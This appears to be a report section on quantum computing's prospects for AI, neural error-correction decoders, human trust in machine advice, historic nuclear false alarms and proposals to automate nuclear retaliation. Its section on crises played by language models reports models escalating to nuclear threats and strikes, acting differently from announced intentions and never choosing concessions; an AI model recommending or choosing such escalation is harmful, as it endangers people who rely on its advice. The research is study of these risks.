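In many such circuits, changing any one setting has almost no effect on the output. Researchers call this a barren plateau, because finding a better setting is like looking for the way downhill on flat ground. The typical effect of a setting can shrink exponentially as qubits are added, and the number of runs needed to detect it then grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n qubits. With 50 qubits, adjusting one setting once would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or some 36,000 years at a thousand runs a second. Shallow or highly symmetrical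 circuits can avoid the problem, but classical computers can often simulate those.

Some other quantum gains disappeared when researchers found better classical algorithms. The best-known case is a 2016 quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from the choices of others. It seemed exponentially faster than any classical algorithm. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that much of the gain came from an assumption about how the data were stored. The same storage lets a classical computer quickly pick out the largest and most informative entries, which is enough when a few underlying tastes explain most of the choices. The quantum algorithm can still be faster, but not exponentially. Researchers call finding such a classical algorithm "dequantising" the quantum one.

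Dequantising an algorithm shows that a comparison with the best known classical method can quickly go out of date, though it does not prove that quantum computers are useless for the task. AI is now speeding up the search for better classical methods.

### What the 2024 benchmarks found

By 2024, published experiments gave a very favourable picture of quantum machine learning. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) examined 55 papers in the field that used the word "outperform". About 40 per cent claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported that the quantum model had failed to do so.

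They then tested 12 well-known quantum models on 160 small datasets, using classical simulations of up to 18 qubits. The simulations had no noise, which gave the quantum models better conditions than real hardware would have. Ordinary classical models still did better overall, although the researchers had not used the most advanced ones. Nearly all the quantum models did particularly badly on the easiest task, separating two groups of points that a flat boundary could divide.

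Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left it performing as well as before or better, which suggests that entanglement was not responsible for the model's success in those cases. Hybrid models, which placed a quantum circuit inside a classical method, performed about as well as the classical method alone.

Bowles and colleagues also showed how honest researchers could have produced the published record favouring quantum models. In a simulation, they gave quantum models a true average accuracy of 55 per cent and classical models 65 per cent. Each of 100 researchers tried 20 quantum models and published only the best, comparing it with one classical model. The published quantum models averaged 74 per cent.

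Shrinking the test images also weakened the benchmarks. Quantum simulations can handle only tens of inputs, so researchers often reduced a standard set of handwritten digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to a much smaller size. At 4 × 4 pixels, about 70 per cent of the test images also appear in the training set. An image of a missile launcher would be just as uninformative at that size. Of 15 papers the team checked, only four required the model to distinguish all ten digits.

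All three researchers worked at Xanadu, which builds quantum computers, so they had no commercial reason to play down the field. Their results are good evidence against the small models of that time but much weaker evidence about large quantum computers, because anything a classical machine can simulate is too small to show a quantum speed-up.

### The strongest results since then

The most favourable new proof concerns memory. Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google, MIT and the company Oratomic found a way for a quantum computer to use classical data without storing them. The computer receives one random sample at a time, adjusts its state slightly and discards the sample.

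Suppose there are 1,000 possible items, each labelled 0 or 1, and 100,000 samples arrive, so each item appears about 100 times. Whenever an item labelled 1 appears, the computer rotates the phase of that item's part of the quantum state by 1.8 degrees. After about 100 appearances, the rotations add up to 180 degrees, which flips the sign of the amplitude. This is the same operation as a query in Grover's algorithm, and it acts on all the items in superposition.

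With this method, the quantum computer can sort items into two classes using memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features (the measurements that describe each item). For some datasets, a classical computer given the same number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the number of features. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, so no classical algorithm can, in general, match the method's memory use with the same number of samples.

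If a problem takes C classical queries or Q quantum ones, the guaranteed memory advantage is about C/Q². For a search of N items, C is about N and Grover's algorithm brings Q down to about √N, so the ratio is roughly 1 and there is no memory benefit. A memory advantage therefore needs a problem that a quantum computer can solve with fewer queries than the square root of the classical number.

The researchers estimated the practical effect using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits matched the accuracy of classical systems that stored between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers. But a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone holds. The larger promise is an extrapolation, in which the researchers expect a few hundred such qubits to outperform even extremely large classical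 systems.

With this method, loading time still grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. The proof also requires sparse data, in which most features are zero. A film review is sparse because it uses few of the words in the language. But nearly every pixel in a satellite picture has some brightness, so software would first have to convert the picture to a sparser form.

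One of the paper's theorems could matter more for surveillance. If the data keep changing while the rule for classifying them stays roughly the same, a classical computer with too little memory needs vastly more samples than a quantum computer. For example, snow, crops and shadows change a landscape while launchers look much the same. A quantum computer might in theory help a satellite with little memory on board, but putting one in orbit would be far harder than adding a memory chip.

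*Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* introduces a quantum language model that is practical to train and has a large, proven efficiency advantage over classical networks. The advantage comes from contextuality, a quantum effect in which the result of a measurement cannot be fixed independently of the other measurements made with it. The model might suit text in which words are ambiguous until later ones settle their meaning. The proof does not show that intercepted messages have enough ambiguity of the right kind for a quantum model to beat the best current language models.

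The main theoretical result on the other side came in November 2026, when the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem, presented in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), concerns yes-or-no questions about a string of random bits. If a quantum computer answers after reading the input T times, a classical computer can predict its answer on almost all strings with a number of reads that grows only as a fixed power of T.

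The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. The new theorem shows that if this chance varies much from one input string to another, at least one bit influences it substantially. A classical computer can read that bit, look for the next influential one and continue until the remaining bits have little effect on the chance of a "yes".

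Whether a picture contains a launcher is a yes-or-no question, but pictures are not random, so the theorem does not rule out a large speed-up for image recognition. Under the theorem, though, an exponential reduction in the number of reads would have to come from a rare pattern in the data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that most specialists had never expected the speed-ups the theorem excludes. Code-breaking, simulations of physics and some kinds of search are unaffected.

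Experiments have advanced too, though mostly outside machine learning. In July 2025 Krelina wrote that no quantum computer had conclusively beaten classical ones on a meaningful problem. A year later, IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* described three papers in which quantum computers went beyond classical methods in sampling and simulating quantum physics, and the researchers could check that the machines had worked properly. These results make it more believable that quantum computers will be useful, but they do not show that a quantum computer can recognise a target.

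Tests of the algorithms proposed for machine learning are still small. In November 2026 the quantum computing company Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase reported running HHL and an optimisation method called QAOA on error-corrected qubits. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the largest QAOA run used 12 error-corrected qubits, built from 97 physical qubits, and the whole computation was not fault-tolerant. Twelve yes-or-no choices have 4,096 combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly, so the experiment tested error correction and could not have shown a speed-up.

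### The optimists' case

Wenting He, one of the optimists, expects quantum computers to do best on small datasets and on problems that need a great deal of calculation, rather than on huge archives. Small datasets are common in nuclear surveillance. The Missouri researchers, for example, had only 94 Chinese missile sites for training. Mathematicians have also proved that some quantum models will be nearly as accurate on new data as on their training data.

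Those proofs are less helpful than they sound. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time in training and 59 per cent afterwards generalises very well but is still a poor detector. The proofs also assume that new examples resemble the training examples, which is not true when a launcher appears in unfamiliar terrain. Classical models outperformed quantum ones on small datasets in 2024, and transfer learning already lets classical models reuse what was learned from millions of other images. A fair test would give quantum and classical models the same 94 sites and the same chance to use other data, then score them in another country.

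The case for using quantum computers on quantum sensor data is stronger in theory. Ordinary software receives only measurement results, and each measurement destroys part of the quantum state. A quantum computer that received several states intact could measure them jointly and extract information that would otherwise require many more separate measurements. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, a 2022 paper by Hsin-Yuan Huang (a co-author of the memory proof) and colleagues, demonstrated such a gain with up to 40 qubits.

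But they prepared the quantum states on the same chip that analysed them. A magnetometer in an aircraft would have to transfer its atoms' state to a quantum memory before vibration and stray fields destroyed it. The state would also have to contain information about the submarine that ordinary measurements miss. If a hull's magnetic field only makes the atoms' spins rotate slightly faster, ordinary measurements may capture most of the information the sensor can provide. Nobody has published a test of this kind on a military target.

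Hybrid image classification is closer to practical use. In a typical design, a classical network reduces a picture to perhaps 16 numbers, which set the angles of operations on 16 qubits. A classical layer then turns measurements of the qubits into a label. Wenting He cites research in which hybrid models improved some aspects of training, but reports that no quantum model has beaten the best classical AI in a real-world demonstration.

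It is hard to tell how much the quantum circuit contributes to a hybrid's accuracy, because the classical network has done most of the recognition by the time it has reduced a picture of 65,536 pixels to 16 numbers. Researchers can check by replacing the circuit with a classical layer that has as many adjustable settings. If accuracy stays the same, as the 2024 comparison of hybrids suggests it often would, the circuit has made the system more expensive without making it more accurate.

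The boldest forecast comes from *Quantum Machine Learning as a Future Battlefield Multiplier* (Stone and Stone, 2025), an article for a US Defense Department information centre. Stone and Stone imagine that in 2055 quantum image detection will process millions of potential targets a million times faster than traditional AI. They expect quantum computers to fit on hypersonic weapons and a battle between thousands of drones to end in less than five minutes. Their main argument is that a quantum computer's power doubles with every added qubit.

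Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, but a measurement still returns only one bit per qubit. The article does not derive or test the factor of a million, and the known algorithms do not imply it. Grover's algorithm needs about 785 queries to search a million potential targets, while a classical search needs 500,000 on average. The speedup would be about 640-fold even if loading the data took no time and quantum operations were as fast as classical ones. A million-fold speedup would require a search of about 2.5 trillion items.

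The time scale is also a problem. Stone and Stone say that identifying and engaging a target takes seconds today. One round of error correction on a superconducting quantum computer takes a millionth of a second, and a picture from a satellite 500 kilometres up takes more than 1,600 times as long to reach the ground. New algorithms and hardware could appear by 2055, so the forecast is not impossible, but the article gives no reason to expect this particular number.

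Wenting He also writes that quantum machine learning could become a "force multiplier", but cites Stone and Stone as the source, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

### How AI helps quantum computers

AI's help to quantum computing is further along. Quantum computers make too many errors for long calculations, so engineers spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. A simple classical version stores the bit 0 as 000 and checks whether neighbouring bits match. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first bit has probably flipped. The checks detect the error without revealing the stored value, which matters because reading a quantum value would disturb it.

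The surface code applies this idea to a grid of d × d qubits that hold the data, with d² − 1 more to perform the checks. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical value undetected. Software called a decoder infers from the failed checks which errors probably occurred. If a round of checks arrives every microsecond and the decoder needs two microseconds to process it, the decoder will be half a million rounds behind after one second.

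Decoding errors in a quantum computer means recognizing patterns in fast, noisy data. Neural networks suit this task, and a simulator can produce as many labelled examples as they need. Senior and colleagues at Google trained a decoder called AlphaQubit 2 on many millions of simulated errors. At distance 23, which takes 1,057 physical qubits, it let through about one logical error in 14 billion rounds, or about one every four hours if each round lasts a microsecond. The simulated hardware was better than any that exists today.

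That version was too slow for superconducting machines. A smaller one was fast enough for them up to distance 11, where there was one logical error in about 270,000 rounds, or roughly one every quarter of a second. A 2.2-hour search would fail at that rate. The smaller decoder was still more accurate than the leading real-time alternatives. Both versions also did well on data recorded from Google's 105-qubit Willow chip at distances 3, 5 and 7.

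Later decoders reduced the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a neural decoder that runs on a single Google AI chip and keeps pace with the quantum computer up to distance 25. Gu (2026), in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, reports a decoder that runs on one programmable chip and handles distance 19 in under a microsecond per round. It lets through 240 times fewer logical errors than earlier real-time hardware decoders. A more accurate decoder reduces the number of physical qubits needed for the same reliability.

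Live tests on quantum processors use smaller codes. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), a neural network corrected errors in a distance-3 code on a superconducting processor while it was running. The network took 124 nanoseconds and the whole loop took 550, well within the 1,250-nanosecond cycle. The corrections were about as good as those calculated after the run. A distance-3 code can reliably correct only one error at a time, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the decoder is fast enough than that it is useful.

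Ordinary processors also do part of the work in larger machines. In December 2026 Quantinuum reported using graphics processors to decode errors while its Helios quantum computer was calculating (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). AI can help design the decoders too. *AI Chip Design* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that IBM's AI agents cut a decoder's estimated delay by a factor of 52 at a cost of $26. This figure is an estimate from a design, which is weaker evidence than a measurement on a finished chip.

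If each of the 60 logical qubits in the memory estimate needed a distance-23 code, the machine would have more than 63,000 physical qubits and a decoder processing error data from all of them. A quantum computer large enough to help AI would therefore rely on fast classical processors, and quite possibly on neural networks, throughout its operation. AI currently contributes more to quantum computing than it receives in return.

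### What would overturn the view

The view that quantum computing assists AI could be wrong, because quantum computers might do the whole job themselves or might not help.

The all-quantum pairing is the most likely way for a quantum computer to take over a task from AI entirely. The computer would receive intact quantum states from a set of sensors and use them to look for a hidden submarine. It would have replaced AI for that task if it found the submarine more often than the best neural network, at the same false alarm rate and in the same time, and if adding machine learning to the quantum system made no difference. It would probably still need a decoder, but only to keep the machine running.

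Mathematical results could provide evidence that quantum computers do not help. Someone might extend the new result on random inputs by proving that natural images lack the patterns that large quantum speed-ups require. Or someone might find a classical algorithm that matches the memory savings by using the regularities of real pictures. The existing proof does not rule this out, because it relies on specially constructed hard datasets, and the researchers did not compare their method with classical ones tailored to particular data.

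A machine with a few hundred logical qubits would allow a direct test of the extrapolation. The test should compare a quantum model with an equally tuned classical model at finding launchers in places absent from the training data. The measured time should include loading the images and reading out the answer. Running the quantum model again without entanglement would then show whether quantum physics had contributed to its score.

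## Experiments with people who receive machine advice, and the record of false alarms

Sensors, fusion software and any future quantum computer would all pass their results to a warning crew, a commander or a president. Better processing leads to better decisions only if those people accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Experiments can measure how often people do this, but almost always with nothing serious at stake, and the history of nuclear warning includes very few cases from which to learn how they act when the stakes are real.

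### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Relying on a machine's output and rejecting it can both be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot air-defence missiles killed three friendly airmen. The missiles' automated tracking and identification had failed, and the crews usually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*,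 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on machine advice in a security setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and said whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

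People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This effect was modest, as were the others. Harder pictures raised the chance of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

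Changing an answer can also be sensible. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system.

The 2026 follow-up was a better test because it used future officers and measured how often they followed wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also switched nearly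 twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. This figure is probably misleading. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

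It is hard to say how much of the difference between the groups comes from military training. The members of the public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. One of the three researchers works at West Point. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, which matter a great deal in missile warning, where a crew might overlook an attack because the software did not flag it.

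### Crises played by language models

Staff officers may also ask a language model what a rival is likely to do or which options to put before a leader. Several groups have tested what models choose in a nuclear crisis, mostly by having them play the leaders themselves. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

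Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players announced an intention, then chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one.

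| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further (%) | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further (%) | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

In the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose all-out war once and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

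Other researchers got very different results by changing the rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, with no set goals, and let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that assigned goals cause escalation, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. Running one game hundreds of times, with and without an assigned goal, would be a better test.

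The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of games. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

The rate of nuclear use in single answers is not directly comparable with the rate over whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 28 per cent chance over a game (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below Payne's rates, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the game's goals, deadlines and rivalries, or from differences between the models.

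The instability of the model's answers is the finding most relevant to decision support. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others, which an officer who asked only once would not know. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

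None of this predicts what leaders would do. A model has no family or city to lose, and its choices depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and newer models have replaced the ones in all these studies. Even games with human players are a poor guide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that in one scenario of a war game with officers, officials and academics, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack, though no real leader has ordered one since 1945.

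### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack from an exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and established within about six minutes that no sensor had detected a launch. Better software for recognising attacks might have made matters worse, because exercise designers try to make their attacks look real, and a good classifier would have classified this one as real. Fusion software that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have helped. Machine learning could make this kind of mix-up more likely, because developers need many simulated attacks for training.

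On 3 June 1980, US screens showed two incoming missiles, then 200, then other numbers that made no sense. A cheap computer chip had failed in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command centres, and was putting 2s where there should have been zeros. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers noticed that the numbers kept changing and that different command centres had different totals, and the sensors showed no launches. The fault recurred three days later, which helped engineers to find the chip. Better recognition of missiles would not have prevented the false alarm. Software that looks for faulty equipment, which Agahi recommends, would probably have caught the fault, but so would a checksum, a number that both ends calculate from the message and compare.

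On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Better recognition of launches could have prevented the alarm, as could a second satellite watching from another angle. But a model trained on the system's first year of data might have had no examples of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. An officer might also have been less inclined to doubt a system that had been right for twenty years.

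On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket off northern Norway that resembled a missile from a US submarine. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. By most accounts, President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and the alarm ended after a few minutes when the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Adding an infrared satellite could have made matters worse by confirming the launch, which was real. Software that checked the list of announced launches would have helped, provided someone had entered Norway's notice.

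Better recognition would clearly have helped in one of the four cases. Fusion would have helped in more cases, but only if it included the right information, such as raw sensor data or launch notices. In 1979 and 1980, people caught the errors because they could check the sensors without relying on the faulty computers. A modern system that fed every screen and telephone briefing from the same fusion software would remove that check.

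Four good outcomes are much too short a record to show that people reliably catch these errors. If people had a 47 per cent chance of catching each false alarm, independently, they would still catch all four about 5 per cent of the time. This is not an estimate of the real rate, because there were other alarms and governments may have kept some secret.

VRYAN, another Soviet program from the same period, estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that fitted their fears, so it reinforced what they already believed. More processing power would only have produced the same biased answer sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a US intelligence review that found the selective input contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

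### Whether speed gives leaders more time

General Cotton argues that AI would let staff bring a president new options in minutes instead of hours. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, says AI could help officials "understand escalation pathways", but that "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons. The 1979 false alarm gives some support to the idea that software could save time, since officers took several minutes to check the sensors and a computer could have compared the data in seconds.

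In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn of the opposite danger, that current AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

Software that shortened the first assessment by two minutes would help a president only if the staff did not fill that time with more briefing and the adversary did not speed up as well. Experience with conventional targeting is not encouraging. Before 2026, twenty people in one US Army corps used the Maven system to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand, according to Kahn and colleagues. A commander could use that gain to check each target more carefully, but in Iran the United States used it to strike thousands of targets in a short time. Nuclear warning differs in an important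 way, because there is no long list of targets waiting and a president has every reason to use spare minutes to think.

The other worry is misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better warning software would raise fewer false alarms, but crews might therefore be more likely to believe each one, especially if they could not see how the software reached its conclusion.

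Suppose an old system raises ten serious false alarms in a decade and the crew wrongly accepts 1 per cent of them, an average of 0.1 per decade. If new software raises only one, the crew would have to accept 10 per cent of false alarms before its extra trust cancelled the benefit. In the aircraft experiment, the public was only about twice as likely as the cadets to follow wrong advice, so a tenfold improvement in the software might well outweigh the extra trust. But nobody in that experiment had spent ten years with a system that was always right. An experiment that gave real warning crews one planted error after months of correct alerts would be far more informative.

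### Automated retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave too little time to respond to a first strike. An attack might cripple the command system before the president could order retaliation. They suggested that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, so that an enemy could not hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership.

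The problem is real, but there are other ways to deal with it. Submarines at sea would survive the first strike. A president can also authorise other people in advance to order retaliation, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances.

The danger of an automated system depends largely on what triggers it. The Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, ground-vibration and air-pressure sensors to look for evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded. It then checked whether it could still reach the leadership, and gave its crew the authority to launch only if it could not. None of the four false alarms would have met those conditions, because nothing had exploded. A system that launched as soon as its sensors reported missiles in flight might have started a war in 1983.

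A government might also want to automate nuclear launch to support an attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a country such as Russia could invade a neighbour and threaten automatic nuclear retaliation against anyone who intervened. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may be more credible if a leader has handed the decision to a computer programmed to launch regardless of the consequences.

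Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions, President Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

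In an experiment with 800 members of the public, automation raised participants' estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Participants also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically clear effect on willingness to defy it.

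The third experiment used 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in control, and saw no clear difference in the risk of an accident. They were still about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

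These experiments tested whether a threat frightens its target, not whether operators trust machines too much. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis that would be very hard to know, and doubt would weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they consider international limits on it a possible remedy. Their results suggest that some leaders could be tempted to adopt it, but the effect was weakest among the people closest to real decisions.

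### Making human control operational

Most official promises to keep a human in control don't say what that person must be able to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that such promises are not enough, because AI also affects how officials detect threats, interpret warnings and compare options.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. The organisation warns that both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

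Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state can carry out a fail-safe review alone, without revealing its weaknesses to rivals, but a secret review cannot reassure them. An agreement could, though each side would have to reveal something about its command system or accept the other's word.

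Neither proposal seems to have drawn a detailed public reply yet. Lowther and McGiffin's earlier argument suggests one objection, that requiring a human to approve every launch could leave nobody able to retaliate after a successful strike on the leadership. The cadet study suggests another, that governments may get more from training crews than from negotiating a definition of control if training halves the rate at which people follow wrong advice. However, the study cannot show that training caused the difference in that rate.

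A fail-safe review could test some of this directly. The reviewers could plant false alarms in exercises, on computers kept apart from the live system, and record how many the crews accept with and without AI advice. They could also cut off the fusion software and time how long officers take to reach the raw sensor data by another route. In 1979, reaching that data took about six minutes, most of the time a president would have to decide under Blair's schedule.
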